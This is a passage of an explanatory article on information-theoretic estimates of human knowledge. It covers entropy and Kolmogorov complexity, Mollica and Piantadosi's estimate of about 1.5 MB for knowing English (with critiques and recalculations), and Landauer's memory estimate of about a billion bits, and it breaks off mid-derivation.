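# How much information there is in human language, innate cognition and culture: the main estimates

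## What it means to measure human knowledge in bits

The information content of human language, cognition and culture is the amount of information needed to specify what people know, inherit and pass on to one another. Estimates of it help show how much a reasoner who had never met human beings would have to find out about them. Researchers in psychology, genetics, computer science and philosophy have each estimated some part of this amount. Their estimates range from a few hundred bits to hundreds of terabytes, mostly because they measured different things, such as the words an adult knows or the most a brain could store. Comparing the estimates requires a few ideas from information theory, which Claude Shannon founded in 1948, and from its algorithmic branch, which Ray Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin developed independently in the 1960s.

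### Bits, entropy and information gain

A bit is the information that settles a choice between two equally likely possibilities. Two bits settle a choice among four, and three bits a choice among eight. In general, picking one of *N* equally likely options takes log₂ *N* bits. Identifying a word chosen at random from a dictionary of 40,000 words therefore takes about 15.3 bits, and a guesser who halves the remaining words with each yes-or-no question will need 15 or 16 questions. Eight million bits make one megabyte (MB).

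Entropy is the average number of bits needed to remove someone's uncertainty about which of several possibilities is true. Information gain is the entropy before learning something minus the entropy after. For example, someone guessing a word from about 40,000 equally likely ones starts with an entropy of 15.3 bits. If a hint narrows the field to 40 words, 5.3 bits remain, so the information gain is 10 bits.

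Real possibilities are seldom equally likely. An outcome of probability *p* carries log₂(1/*p*) bits, and entropy, *H* = Σ *p* log₂(1/*p*), is the average over all outcomes, weighted by probability. If four outcomes have probabilities of 50%, 25%, 12.5% and 12.5%, learning that the first occurred yields one bit, the second two bits, and either of the others three. The average is 1.75 bits, compared with 2 bits if all four were equally likely. Entropy also determines, to within one bit, how much storage a message needs on average. *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* (Grünwald and Vitányi, 2008) sets out Shannon's proof that the best possible code for messages from a random source has an average length between *H* and *H* + 1 bits.

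This way of measuring information requires a list of possibilities and their probabilities, and for many human things nobody has such a list. Kolmogorov (1968), in *Three Approaches to the Quantitative Definition of Information*, asked what it could mean to treat *War and Peace* as one draw from a set of "possible novels". He had the same doubt about the hereditary information needed to reproduce a roach. Counting all the forms of life that have ever existed gives under 100 bits, which he thought ridiculously low. Those bits are only enough to pick out a species from a catalogue that someone already has.

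### Kolmogorov complexity

Kolmogorov solved this by dropping the list and considering the object alone. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object, written *K*(*x*), is the length of the shortest program that produces it on a fixed computer.

The first million binary digits of pi look patternless, but a short program can compute them once it has the number 1,000,000, which takes about 20 bits to write down. A million coin flips look much the same, but they almost always have no program much shorter than a million bits. Grünwald and Vitányi (2008), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, derive this by counting programs. There are fewer than 2^*m* programs shorter than *m* bits, which is too few for every *m*-bit string to have one. Of all the strings of a given length, fewer than one in a thousand has a program more than 10 bits shorter than the string itself.

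If a short program can compute the probabilities of a random source, the average complexity of the source's messages is close to the source's entropy. Researchers can therefore start with a psychologist's measure of uncertainty and end with something like a file size.

No program can compute *K*(*x*) for every *x*, so researchers estimate an upper bound, for instance with a file compressor such as gzip. The bound is the size of the compressed file plus the size of the decompressor. It may be a poor bound. For example, a short program can generate the digits of pi, but gzip can't use that regularity to compress them.

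### The choice of reference machine

A program's length also depends on the programming language. The computer or decoder relative to which one counts the length is the reference machine. According to the invariance theorem, for any two universal reference machines (machines able to run any program, given suitable instructions) there is a constant *C* such that

|*K*₁(*x*) − *K*₂(*x*)| ≤ *C* for every *x*.

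The proof is that putting a Java translator, written in LISP, in front of a Java program for *x* turns it into a LISP program for *x*. The translator's length doesn't depend on *x*, so the shortest LISP program for *x* is longer than the shortest Java program by at most that fixed length. A translator in the other direction gives the opposite bound.

*Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) treats the constant *C* as possibly large but irrelevant for strings that are long enough. But human vocabularies and genomes have a finite length, so the size of *C* matters. Kolmogorov guessed that reasonable choices of machine would differ by hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands, which would make the complexity of *War and Peace* well defined for practical purposes. *All Kolmogorov complexity functions are optimal, but are some more optimal?* (Bauwens, Kozachinskiy and Shen, 2025)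 gives a higher estimate of 10,000 to 100,000 bits, based on a rough analogy with 8-bit computers, where an interpreter for a language like Pascal could fit into several kilobytes. Much smaller universal machines exist, including one that John Tromp built in combinatory logic, which takes only 425 bits to write down.

In 2019 the cognitive scientists Mollica and Piantadosi estimated that an English speaker's knowledge of the language amounts to 1.5 MB, or 12 million bits. Even 100,000 bits is less than 1% of that. But for an estimate of a few hundred bits, Kolmogorov's optimistic constant is already as large as the estimate itself.

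These guesses all concern ordinary programming languages. The theorem covers any universal machine, including a contrived one with *War and Peace* built in, which prints the novel when its input is a single 0 and, when the input starts with a 1, runs the rest as a normal program. Relative to that machine, the novel has a complexity of one bit. A milder version of this problem arises whenever an object's natural decoder is complex, as with cells, which decode DNA. A computer program that did the same job would have to include a description of how cells read genes and build proteins, and nobody knows how long the shortest such description is. If it came to a few megabytes, it would be negligible compared with the whole human genome, at roughly 750 MB, but larger than the English speaker's 1.5 MB.

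### What a figure can refer to

Capacity is the most information that a store such as a genome or a brain could hold. Content is the information it holds that is relevant to the question being studied. A one-terabyte disk has the same capacity whether it holds an encyclopedia or noise, so capacity is an upper limit on content and may be far above it.

Kolmogorov complexity does not by itself separate content from noise. Aaronson's *The First Law of Complexodynamics* relates Kolmogorov's observation that a random string has close to the greatest possible complexity, yet knowing that it is random tells you nearly everything you might want to know about it. Theorists have tried to measure the content alone with a quantity called sophistication, which is roughly the length of the shortest program that describes a set in which the string is a typical member. A random string scores low because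 it is typical of the set of all strings of its length, which a very short program can describe. A highly regular string also scores low, because its own program is short. Only strings with a lot of structure score high. Grünwald and Vitányi give the example of a record of astronomical observations. One part of its shortest description gives the law of gravity and the settings of the observations, and the other part gives the measurement errors. Someone who wants to predict an eclipse needs only the first part, though the errors may take up more bits.

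The number of bits also depends on how exact the description has to be. Specifying a quantity to within a thousandth of its range takes about 10 bits, and to within a millionth about 20. For language the tolerance is harder to state. Kolmogorov proposed measuring the entropy of all the Russian texts that would count as accurate translations of a given foreign text. If there are a million equally likely translations, a reader who would accept any of them needs about 20 fewer bits than a reader who wants a particular one word for word. The difference grows with the length of the text, since the translator has some freedom in every sentence. Similarly, a reasoner can converse with English speakers without an exact copy of any one speaker's memory.

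A description can be short when the recipient already has most of what it describes. The conditional complexity *K*(*x*|*y*) is the length of the shortest program that produces *x* when given *y* as an input. Portuguese and Spanish might have about the same complexity on their own, but Portuguese has a much lower complexity given Spanish, because a Spanish speaker already knows much of the grammar and can guess many of the words. The complexity of the two languages together is therefore well below the sum of their separate complexities. The difference is their mutual information, the amount of information each contains about the other.

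Guessing experiments show how much a recipient's prior knowledge can contribute. At Moscow State University, people tried to guess how literary texts would continue, and their success gave upper estimates of 0.9 to 1.4 bits per character. Texts constrained only by Russian grammar and a standard dictionary had about 1.9 bits per character. Kolmogorov called the lower figures conditional because the guessers drew on what they knew of the language, the style and the subject. At one bit per character, a novel of a million characters comes to 0.125 MB, but this excludes its readers' knowledge of Russian. If that knowledge is similar in size to Mollica and Piantadosi's estimate of 1.5 MB for English, it is about twelve times the size of the novel, and a reasoner who had never met human beings would have to acquire both.

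### How much evidence a reasoner needs

Conditional complexity sets a minimum on the evidence needed to learn something. Suppose a reasoner starts with background knowledge *y*, receives data *d*, and works out *x*. The data and the reasoner's method together describe *x* given *y*, so their combined length must be at least *K*(*x*|*y*), the length of the shortest such description. If the method is counted as part of the background knowledge, the data must contain at least as many bits as it takes to specify *x* given that knowledge.

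Yudkowsky's *How Much Evidence Does It Take* (2007) illustrates a probabilistic version with a lottery. A player must match six numbers drawn from seventy, which allows 131,115,985 combinations, or about 27 bits. The player has some boxes that always beep for the winning combination and beep for a losing one a quarter of the time. A beep is thus four times as likely for the winner, so each independent box that beeps supplies two bits of evidence. Fourteen boxes supply 28 bits, and a combination that passes all fourteen has about two chances in three of being the winner. Bringing the chance of error below 1% takes 34 bits, whereas a truthful message naming the winner would need only 27. Noisy evidence requires only a few extra bits to reach that confidence because each one doubles the odds.

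The rule gives a minimum, and a reasoner can receive many times that much data without learning anything relevant. A terabyte of readings from a distant star contains eight trillion bits, but presumably next to nothing about which sound English speakers use for "dog". The relevant quantity is the mutual information between the data and the target, which is zero when the two are independent. Grünwald and Vitányi explain that no computation on the data alone can increase it. Redundant data don't increase it either. A second copy of a book adds no information to the first, and neither would a fifteenth box that always beeped along with the fourteenth.

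Someone with enough relevant bits may still be unable to work out the rest. Kolmogorov acknowledged that his definition ignores the difficulty of running a program, and that some objects with very short programs would take far too long to compute in practice. So a low figure for some part of human knowledge means that the quantity of data is not an obstacle, but it does not show that an outsider could easily work that part out. A high figure is more decisive if it measures content the outsider needs and does not already have, because reasoning cannot supply the missing bits.

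### Fermi estimates

Many of the published numbers are Fermi estimates, named after the physicist Enrico Fermi. To make one, researchers break an unknown quantity into factors they can roughly guess, then multiply them together. For example, a keen reader might read 20 books a year for 50 years. At half a million characters per book and one bit per character, the information in that lifetime of reading is 500 million bits, or about 60 MB.

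Such a sum is useful for its order of magnitude. If each of the four guesses is typically off by a factor of two and the errors are independent, they will partly cancel, and the product will typically be off by a factor of about four. That is accurate enough to tell megabytes from terabytes. Mistakes about what to count do not cancel. Someone who counted eight bits for every character, as a plain text file does, would get 500 MB for the same shelf of books. Neither total is an estimate of how much the reader remembers.

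## The 1.5 megabytes an English speaker learns

In *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition*, Mollica and Piantadosi (2019) built their figure from five Fermi estimates, covering the sounds of English, the forms of its words, their meanings, how common each word is, and syntax, the rules for combining words into sentences. For each part, they estimated how much information an adult has gained compared with a learner who has not yet heard any English.

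| Part of the language | Lower bound (bits) | Best guess (bits) | Upper bound (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech sounds | 375 | 750 | 1,500 |
| Word forms | 200,000 | 400,000 | 640,000 |
| Word meanings | 553,809 | 12,000,000 | 40,000,000 |
| Word frequency | 40,000 | 80,000 | 120,000 |
| Syntax | 134 | 697 | 1,394 |
| Total | 794,318 | 12,481,447 | 40,762,894 |

The best guess for how much information an English speaker learns about the language is 1.56 MB, with a range from 0.1 MB to 5.1 MB. This is an estimate of what a speaker has learned, not of how much they could store. Word meanings make up 96% of the best guess, and everything else takes up about 60 kilobytes.

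### Speech sounds

A phoneme is a sound that can distinguish one word from another, like the /p/ and /b/ of "pin" and "bin". Listeners tell those two apart partly by voice onset time, the delay between when the lips open and when the vocal cords start to vibrate. Mollica and Piantadosi assumed that a learner starts by treating every delay from −200 to 200 milliseconds as equally likely. The entropy of this flat distribution is the logarithm of its width, here log₂ 400, or 8.6 bits. An adult expects the delays for a given phoneme to follow a bell curve with a standard deviation σ, which has an entropy of ½ log₂(2πeσ²). Mollica and Piantadosi took σ from earlier research on speech perception.

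The gain was 5 bits for voiced sounds such as /b/ and 3 bits for voiceless ones such as /p/, which imply standard deviations of about 3 and 12 milliseconds respectively. It was 3 bits for the pitch of the hiss that separates /f/ from /s/, and 15 bits in total for the two resonant frequencies that identify a vowel. Consonants depend on more cues than these, so Mollica and Piantadosi assumed three cues per consonant at 5 bits each, which also makes 15 bits. Fifty phonemes at 15 bits each give 750 bits, which they halved and doubled to get their lower and upper bounds. Even a hundredfold error in this estimate would change the 1.5-megabyte total by less than 1%.

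### Word forms

The size of a vocabulary depends on what counts as a word. Estimates run from 20,000 to 80,000 if "dog" and "dogs" count as separate words. If they count as one, the estimate for a typical college student is 12,000 to 17,000, although a later study found more than twice as many. The linguist Ray Jackendoff estimated that adults also understand 25,000 idioms. Mollica and Piantadosi settled on 40,000 words and idioms together. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model* (2026) gives a similar number, about 42,000 dictionary headwords for a 20-year-old American, not counting idioms.

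Learning a word removes all uncertainty about its sequence of sounds, so the information gained equals the initial uncertainty. Mollica and Piantadosi estimated this uncertainty with simple statistical models that predict each sound in a word from the sounds before it. A model based only on how common each sound is gave an average of 43 bits per word. The average fell to 33 bits when the model used one preceding sound, 24 with two and 16 with three. Since the number was still falling steeply, they guessed that the true figure was about 10 bits, with bounds of 5 and 16.

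That extrapolation is open to doubt because Mollica and Piantadosi trained the models on the same list of words that the models then had to predict, and a model that uses more of the preceding sounds has more room to store the words themselves. With 50 phonemes there are 125,000 possible sequences of three sounds, and the model has to store what tends to follow each one that occurs. Mollica and Piantadosi left out the size of the model because they expected it to be far smaller than the lexicon. That assumption is safe for the simplest models but less safe for the one that needs only 16 bits per word. Using 33 bits per word would raise the figure for word forms to 1.3 million bits, and the total by about 7%.

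### Word meanings

There is no accepted theory of what a word's meaning consists of, so Mollica and Piantadosi imagined a space in which each point is a possible meaning and similar meanings lie close together. A child who has never heard "accordion" doesn't know where in this space its meaning lies. After learning the word, the child can place its meaning in a small region, but may still be unsure whether that region includes concertinas. If the whole space has width *R* and the region has width *r*, the information gained depends on the ratio of *R* to *r*.

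They measured the ratio in WordNet, a database that links English words by meaning. For each of 10,000 random nouns, they set *R* to the distance to the farthest word or to one at the median distance, and *r* to the distance to the nearest, 10th nearest or 100th nearest word. Their formula, ½ log₂(*R*/*r*), gave between 0.5 and 2 bits per dimension of the space, and they used 1 bit as their best guess.

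Mollica and Piantadosi chose 300 dimensions, drawing on research into computer models that place words according to how people use them in text. Such models use roughly 100 to 500 dimensions. At one bit per dimension, a word's meaning takes 300 bits, and 40,000 words take 12 million. For the upper bound, they used 500 dimensions at 2 bits each, which gives 40 million bits.

ZME Science quoted Mollica's example of the knowledge such bits represent: a person who knows the word "turkey" can say whether a turkey can fly and whether it can walk.

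The formula contains a mistake. Mollica and Piantadosi define *R* and *r* as standard deviations. Under the bell-curve formula they used for speech sounds, narrowing the standard deviation from *R* to *r* gains

½ log₂(2πe*R*²) − ½ log₂(2πe*r*²) = log₂(*R*/*r*)

bits per dimension, which is twice what they counted. Their version would be correct if *R* and *r* were variances, the squares of standard deviations, but a distance between words corresponds to a standard deviation. By this report's own calculation, the best guess should be 2 bits per dimension, or 600 bits per word. That makes 24 million bits for the vocabulary, about 3 MB, and the upper bound rises to 80 million, or 10 MB.

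The estimate also takes the ratio of distances from WordNet but the number of dimensions from models of text, and the ratio need not be the same in both. Points scattered at random in a space of 300 dimensions tend to be almost equally far from one another. The nearest neighbour is then not much nearer than the rest, and the gain per dimension may be well under one bit. Words are not scattered at random, but their departure from randomness would have to be measured in the same space that supplies the 300 dimensions.

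For a lower bound, Mollica and Piantadosi used a different method. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that people are born with their concepts. A child who already had 40,000 concepts would only have to learn which word goes with which concept. The first word could go with any of the 40,000, so learning its meaning takes log₂(40,000), or about 15.3 bits. The second could go with any of the remaining 39,999, and so on, which makes 40,000! (40,000 factorial) possible pairings. Learning the whole vocabulary therefore takes log₂(40,000!), or about 553,809 bits, which is just under 14 bits per word.

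The gap between 14 bits and 300 bits has the same source as Kolmogorov's trouble with the roach. It takes 14 bits to pick a meaning from a catalogue the learner already has, but 300 bits to describe that meaning to someone who has only the space of possibilities. A reasoner who had never met human beings might have its own concept of water or weight, but probably not of a bachelor or an accordion, so the larger figure is closer to what it would need.

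### Objections to the meaning estimate

In *How much information is in a language*, the computer scientist Denny Vrandečić, one of the founders of Wikidata, wrote that he enjoyed the paper but rejected both of its methods. He objected to the lower bound on the grounds that most meanings do not exist in a child's head before the child learns the word. Some may, such as "mother", "red" and "water", but people need language to build the meanings of many other words.

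This is a good argument against Fodor's theory of concepts, but Mollica and Piantadosi did not need the theory to be true. They used it as the "most nativist" case to find the smallest plausible number. If children have to construct most meanings as well as match them with words, they have more to learn, so 553,809 bits is still a lower bound.

Vrandečić also pointed out that the best-guess sum leaves out the information needed to describe the dimensions themselves. Saying that a word scores high on dimension 212 is useless to someone who doesn't know what dimension 212 is. However, each dimension would need to be described only once for the whole vocabulary. To double the 12 million bits, each of the 300 descriptions would have to take 40,000 bits, or 5,000 characters of plain text. A child gets many of the dimensions from having a body and living among people, but an outsider would need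 an explanation of what makes a thing sweet or a remark rude, which Mollica and Piantadosi's total does not include.

Vrandečić still questions whether the meanings of a language fit into such a space at all. The method reminded him of older attempts to define words with a few features, such as "bachelor" as an unmarried adult. Mollica and Piantadosi acknowledged that their assumptions about meaning were very simple and that they wanted only an order-of-magnitude estimate.

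Dictionaries allow a rough estimate that does not depend on a semantic space. At about one bit per character, a 100-character definition contains about 100 bits, so 40,000 definitions contain about 4 million bits, a third of the best guess. The true figure is presumably higher, because the reader of a dictionary must already know the words in the definitions, and a definition of "turkey" leaves out most of what people know about turkeys.

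Mollica and Piantadosi noted that a word can be much more precise than the distance to its nearest neighbour suggests, which would make 300 bits too low. But they added up the words as if each meaning were independent of the rest, which overstates the vocabulary's total to the extent that meanings overlap. Someone who knows what an oak is, for example, can guess most of the answers about an elm.

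### Word frequency

Speakers also have a sense of how common words are. To measure how precise this sense is, Mollica and Piantadosi ran an online experiment in which 251 people each chose the more common word in 190 pairs. The words came from 20 frequency bands, which excluded the rarest and the most common words. People chose correctly 76.6% of the time.

To interpret this, Mollica and Piantadosi supposed that people sort words into *M* levels of frequency and make an error whenever both words fall in the same level, which happens with probability 1/*M*. An error rate of 23.4% implies about four levels, or 2 bits per word, which gives 80,000 bits for the vocabulary. Their bounds of 1 and 3 bits correspond to two and eight levels.

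But people who cannot tell which of two words is more common will still guess right half the time, so the error rate should be 1/(2*M*). By this report's own calculation, that gives about two levels, or 1 bit per word. The detailed results, however, support the original answer of four levels, because accuracy was about equally poor for words within a stretch of roughly five neighbouring bands, and there were 20 bands in all. The two results may disagree because people's sense of frequency is blurred and has no sharp levels. Frequency is less than 1% of the total whether it takes 40,000 or 80,000 bits.

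### Syntax

Linguists disagree widely about what a speaker's grammar consists of. Mollica and Piantadosi tried to avoid the dispute by counting something any grammar has to determine, namely which words in a sentence belong together. The last two words form a group in "Bill met John", and the first two do in "Jill's sister cried". A learner who knows no English would consider both groupings equally likely for any three words, so knowing the right one takes one bit.

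Longer sentences have many more possible groupings. If every group joins exactly two parts, each of which is a word or a smaller group, the structure of a sentence is a binary tree. The number of binary trees for a sentence of *l* words is the Catalan number *C*ₙ with *n* = *l* − 1, where

*C*ₙ = (2*n*)! / (*n*! (*n* + 1)!).

A three-word sentence has 2 possible trees, a four-word sentence has 5, and an eleven-word sentence has 16,796, so picking the right tree for an eleven-word sentence takes about 14 bits.

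Mollica and Piantadosi looked for sentences that share as little structure as possible, so that adding up their bits would not count the same rules repeatedly. They used 111 examples from David Adger's textbook *Core Syntax*, which are meant to cover the range of interesting constructions. The total was 697 bits, or just over 6 bits per sentence. For the lower bound, they halved the length of each sentence, in case only half of its words belonged to a structure that the other sentences lacked, and got 134 bits. For the upper bound, they assumed that linguists could find twice as many independent sentences, which gives 1,394 bits.

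A binary tree leaves out much of a sentence's grammar. It shows that two words go together, but not that one is a verb and the other its object, or that the verb must agree with its subject. Adding labels gives a rough idea of how much information is missing. The sentences in the set seem to average six or seven words, based on the bits they contribute, and so five or six groups. If each word and each group needed one of 16 labels, at 4 bits each, a sentence would take about 48 more bits and the whole set about 6,000 more. That is nearly nine times the original estimate but still only about 0.05% of the total for the language.

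A larger addition would come from grammar that belongs to particular words. English speakers know that "devour" needs an object, that "sleep" normally doesn't take one, and that the plural of "sheep" is "sheep". At 5 bits per word, such facts would come to 200,000 bits. Whether they count as syntax or vocabulary depends on the theory. Dupre's *Innateness and Language*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes construction grammar, an approach in which children first store whole phrases and then form more and more abstract patterns from them. On that view, there's no clear boundary between vocabulary and syntax. The low figure for syntax therefore covers only the general patterns of sentence structure, not what speakers know about individual words.

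A very different theory gives a similar number for those general patterns. In the "principles and parameters" framework that Noam Chomsky introduced in 1981, all languages share a common plan and differ in the settings of two-way switches called parameters. One parameter might determine whether verbs come before or after their objects. *Grammatical Parameters from a Gene-like Code to Self-Organizing Attractors* (2023) says that linguists once called this the "twenty questions" model, and that the number of parameters has grown remarkably since. *Stable variation in multidimensional competition* (2020) cites an estimate by Longobardi and Guardiano of 63 parameters for noun phrases alone and at least hundreds overall.

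A parameter with two settings carries at most one bit, and less if other parameters partly determine it, so a few hundred parameters carry at most a few hundred bits. This figure and the 697-bit estimate assume different starting points, so their agreement is weaker support than it looks. A child who only has to set parameters already has a list of them, which might take many more bits to describe than the settings do. The learner in Mollica and Piantadosi's calculation has no such list and knows only that sentences form binary trees.

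### The rate of learning and what the total leaves out

Learning 12.48 million bits over 18 years means learning 1,900 bits a day. Most of this is the meanings of about six new words a day. Even at the lower bound, a child must learn 121 bits a day. Mollica and Piantadosi illustrate that rate with a string of 120 ones and zeros, which spells "hiddenaccordion" in the standard computer code for letters. They ask the reader to imagine a child memorising another such string every day and never forgetting any.

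People hear enough speech to learn this much information. According to *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model*, a person has taken in between 30 million and 400 million words by the age of 20. Learning 12.48 million bits from them requires retaining an average of 0.03 to 0.4 bits per word. People also learn what words mean from what they see and do while others are speaking.

Mollica and Piantadosi list several kinds of knowledge that their total leaves out: pragmatics (how people work out what a speaker means beyond the literal words), the relations between sentences in a conversation, prosody (the rhythm and melody of speech), and familiarity with particular speakers and accents. They left these out mostly because nobody has defined the possibilities well enough to count them. They also omitted knowledge of which words are likely to follow which, to avoid counting the same thing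 twice, since anyone who knows what walking is can work out that "Mary walks" and "John walks" are likely sentences. All these omissions make the total too low, by an unknown amount. Pragmatics and prosody could be especially important to an outsider, who without pragmatics would understand "Can you pass the salt?" as a question about someone's abilities.

The estimate could still be off by a factor of two or more, since doubling the figure for meanings alone would raise it to 3 MB. A few megabytes is a reasonable order of magnitude for the parts of language that Mollica and Piantadosi measured. That is a small share of what people remember. The psychologist Thomas Landauer estimated that an adult's memory holds about a billion bits in total, or 125 MB.

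### Other languages and second languages

All the figures are for English. According to ZME Science, Mollica thought they were broad enough that they might also apply to other languages. There is some evidence for this for word forms. In *Phonotactic Complexity and its Trade-offs*, Pimentel, Roark and Cotterell (2020) compared the words for 1,016 basic concepts across 106 languages. They trained neural networks on some of each language's words and tested them on others, so that memorising the list would not improve a model's score. Languages whose sounds are easier to predict tended to have longer words, with a correlation of −0.74 between bits per phoneme and average word length.

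The information in a word form is its length multiplied by the bits per phoneme. If one factor falls as the other rises, the product tends to vary less across languages than if the two were unrelated. Pimentel and colleagues studied only the forms of basic words, so their result does not directly apply to meanings, which make up most of the total.

A second language should take far fewer bits to learn than a first. An English-speaking adult who starts to learn Spanish already has concepts for most Spanish words, as the 553,809-bit calculation assumes, so the objection that the meanings do not exist before the words is much weaker here. Adding Mollica and Piantadosi's best guesses for everything except meaning to those 553,809 bits gives about 1.04 million bits, or 0.13 MB. Words that resemble their translations would reduce this figure, and words without an exact translation would increase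 it.

*Considerations on Classical and Quantum Bits* repeats an earlier figure of about 4 million bits (0.5 MB) for the knowledge of a foreign language. That is a third of the 1.5 MB best guess for a native speaker's English. Allowing 1.5 MB for each of a bilingual speaker's languages would therefore count most of the meanings twice.

### How much grammar must be innate

Nativists about language hold that children are born with abilities or knowledge specific to language. Empiricists hold that children learn language with abilities they also use for other things. As Dupre explains, modern empiricists accept that some of these abilities are innate. The psychologist Michael Tomasello, for example, credits children with innate abilities to recognise patterns, follow other people's attention and understand their intentions.

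Much of this debate has been about syntax, which Mollica and Piantadosi think is unfortunate. By their count, syntax takes up about as many bits as the meanings of two or three words. A child who learned it in the first five years would need to learn one bit every two or three days. They concluded that if anything specific to language is innate, it most likely helps with word meanings, where the child has far more to learn. In 2019 they saw no viable account from either side of how children learn those meanings. Piantadosi (2024) has since credited language models with interpreting word meanings as well as mastering complex syntax, though.

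Young (2019), in *Researchers calculate acquiring a language requires learning 1.5 megabytes of data*, also concluded that innate knowledge of syntax would not be especially helpful, since syntax is fairly easy to learn. This does not follow from the number of bits. Choosing the right grammar from 2⁶⁹⁷ possibilities (about 10²¹⁰, compared with some 10⁸⁰ atoms in the universe) takes only 697 bits, but the evidence has to supply them, and Chomsky's main argument for nativism is that it does not.

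Dupre sets out Chomsky's best-known example of this "poverty of the stimulus". To turn "The man is tall" into a question, an English speaker moves "is" to the front. A child who heard only short sentences like this could infer either of two rules: move the first "is", or move the "is" of the main clause. From "The man who is tall is in the room", the second rule produces "Is the man who is tall in the room?", while the first produces "Is the man who tall is in the room?", a mistake that Chomsky said children never make. Yet he thought that a person might go through much of life without hearing a sentence that shows which rule is right.

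Choosing between these two rules takes one bit if they are equally likely at the start. But if none of the sentences a child hears is evidence for one rule over the other, a million more of the same kind won't help, and the child's preference for the correct rule must come from somewhere else. Nativists say it is innate. The size of a grammar therefore doesn't show how much of it a child could learn, and a nativist can accept the figure of 697 bits without changing position.

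Mollica and Piantadosi's calculation also assumes part of what is in dispute. Chomsky concluded from the example that the rules of grammar apply to the structure of a sentence and not to the order of its words. A learner who starts with a list of binary trees already assumes that sentences have structure, and the 697 bits do not include the information needed to discover this. That information may be only a few bits, since a short program can generate every binary tree. But a child inclined to count words from left to right might need a lot of evidence to give up that habit, even if a linguist could state the alternative briefly.

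The calculation also omits the knowledge that some sentences are impossible. English speakers can say "Selim will sell his car and his bike" but reject "What will Selim sell his car and?" Nativists ask how children learn to reject such sentences if they hear only acceptable ones. Empiricists have answers to both examples. Tomasello argues that children keep together phrases that refer to one thing, such as "the man who is tall", and never hear strings like "the man who tall". Others attribute some forbidden questions to how speakers divide information into main point and background. Dupre considers the poverty of the stimulus the strongest argument for nativism, and notes that critics must answer it separately for each feature of grammar.

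The case for innate help with word meanings is also incomplete. The large number of bits shows that children need a powerful way of learning words, but not that this ability evolved for language. If a parent says "dog" while both parent and child are looking at one, a child who can follow the parent's gaze has a good idea of what the word means. Much of the 300 bits may then be knowledge about dogs, which the child could acquire without hearing the word.

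## Landauer's estimate of what an adult remembers

What a child knows about dogs is a small part of everything a person has learned and still remembers. In *How Much Do People Remember?* (1986), Landauer estimated that total at about a billion bits, or 125 MB, which is 80 times Mollica and Piantadosi's figure for the English language. He was estimating how much people retain from what they read, see and hear, not how much their brains could hold.

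### Memory as a channel

Earlier estimates started from the brain's hardware. *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?* (Merkle, 1988) cites the mathematician John von Neumann's estimate of 10²⁰ bits, based on all the nerve impulses in a lifetime. It also cites estimates of around 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ bits, based on the number of synapses (the connections between nerve cells). Merkle objects that the brain is highly redundant and that not every synapse need contribute to memory.

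Landauer worked at Bell Communications Research, which had close ties to Bell Labs, where Shannon had studied the capacity of telephone lines. According to Merkle, Landauer treated memory as a telephone line from the past to the future. An engineer can measure how much a line carries by comparing what goes in with what comes out, without examining the inside of the cable.

Landauer analysed experiments, some of them his own, in which people read text, looked at pictures, or listened to words, sentences, nonsense syllables and short passages of music. Minutes to days later, they took a test. Many tests were multiple-choice or true-or-false, which can detect a memory too faint to recall unprompted. Often a second group took the same test without having seen the material, and their score showed how much an intelligent person could guess. Landauer counted only the difference between the groups'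 scores as memory, converted it into bits, and divided it by the time people had spent on the material.

According to Merkle, Landauer's result was about 2 bits a second for every kind of material. *Information content of human intelligence and life* (Warren Smith, 2006) gives a range of 1 to 3 bits a second.

### Missing words in prose

One experiment used prose passages with words missing at random. People who had never seen a passage guessed 48% of the missing words, and people who had already read it in full guessed 63%. Landauer converted both success rates into bits and calculated the gain from reading as

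log₂(1/0.48) − log₂(1/0.63) = log₂(0.63/0.48) ≈ 0.4 bits per word.

At the speed his participants read, this came to 1.2 bits a second.

Those two figures imply a reading speed of three words a second, or 180 words a minute. Marc Brysbaert (2019), who combined 190 studies of silent reading, found an average of 238 words a minute for non-fiction. If people remember as much per word at that speed, the rate rises to 1.6 bits a second, which makes little difference to an order-of-magnitude estimate.

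### Picture recognition

For pictures, Landauer supposed that memory gives each one a random code of *b* bits. Brady, Konkle and colleagues (2008), in *Visual long-term memory has a massive storage capacity for object details*, set out how this model works. At the test, a person sees an old picture next to a new one and has to pick the old one. If the new picture's code differs from all *n* codes in memory, the person chooses correctly. If it happens to match one of them, the person can't tell which picture is old and guesses, with an even chance of being right. The new code avoids all *n* stored codes with probability (1 − 2⁻ᵇ)ⁿ, so the proportion of correct choices is

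*p* = ½ + ½(1 − 2⁻ᵇ)ⁿ.

Solving for *b* gives the number of bits per picture:

*b* = −log₂[1 − (2*p* − 1)^(1/*n*)].

The psychologist Lionel Standing describes an experiment by Roger Shepard in which people looked at 612 pictures for about 6 seconds each, then were shown pairs of pictures and picked the one they had seen in 98% of them. For these results, the formula gives 13.9 bits per picture, or 2.3 bits a second. Smith reports that Landauer got the same rate for pictures, so Landauer may have used Shepard's data. He got lower figures from other experiments, according to Brady and colleagues. A test with 20 pictures and 99% correct answers gave 10.0 bits per picture, and one with 400 pictures and 86% correct answers gave 10.2 bits.

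A random code is longer than such a test requires, however. In Shepard's experiment, people were wrong 2% of the time, so on this model about 4% of new pictures seemed familiar, and when one did, people guessed and were right about half the time. A memory that accepts every old picture and 4% of all others narrows each old picture down to one twenty-fifth of the possibilities, which takes log₂ 25, or 4.6 bits. The remaining nine bits are about what it takes to tell the 612 pictures apart, which the test didn't require. Counting only the 4.6 bits lowers the rate to 0.8 bits a second, though people may well have remembered more about each picture than their scores prove.

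### The vocabulary estimate

Landauer also used a dictionary study to estimate how many words Stanford students knew. Mollica and Piantadosi report that he converted the words into bits with a phonetic code, at 30 to 50 bits per word. Their own simplest models of English sounds gave 33 and 43 bits per word.

Landauer's estimates all pointed to a total of about a billion bits. The sounds of words can't account for much of that, because even at 50 bits each, 40,000 words come to 2 million bits, or 0.2% of the total. Most of the rest must be memory for other things, such as faces, places, events and facts.

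### The lifetime sum

A person who lives for 70 years and is awake for 16 hours a day has about 1.47 billion waking seconds. Learning 2 bits in each of them gives 2.9 billion bits, or about 370 MB. (Smith gives the sum as 2 billion, but the hours and the rate multiply to 2.9 billion.)

People also forget. Landauer estimated that memory loses about a billionth of its contents every second. If *M* is the number of bits in memory, *r* the rate of learning and *k* the rate of loss, then

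d*M*/d*t* = *r* − *kM*.

For someone who starts with nothing in memory, the solution is

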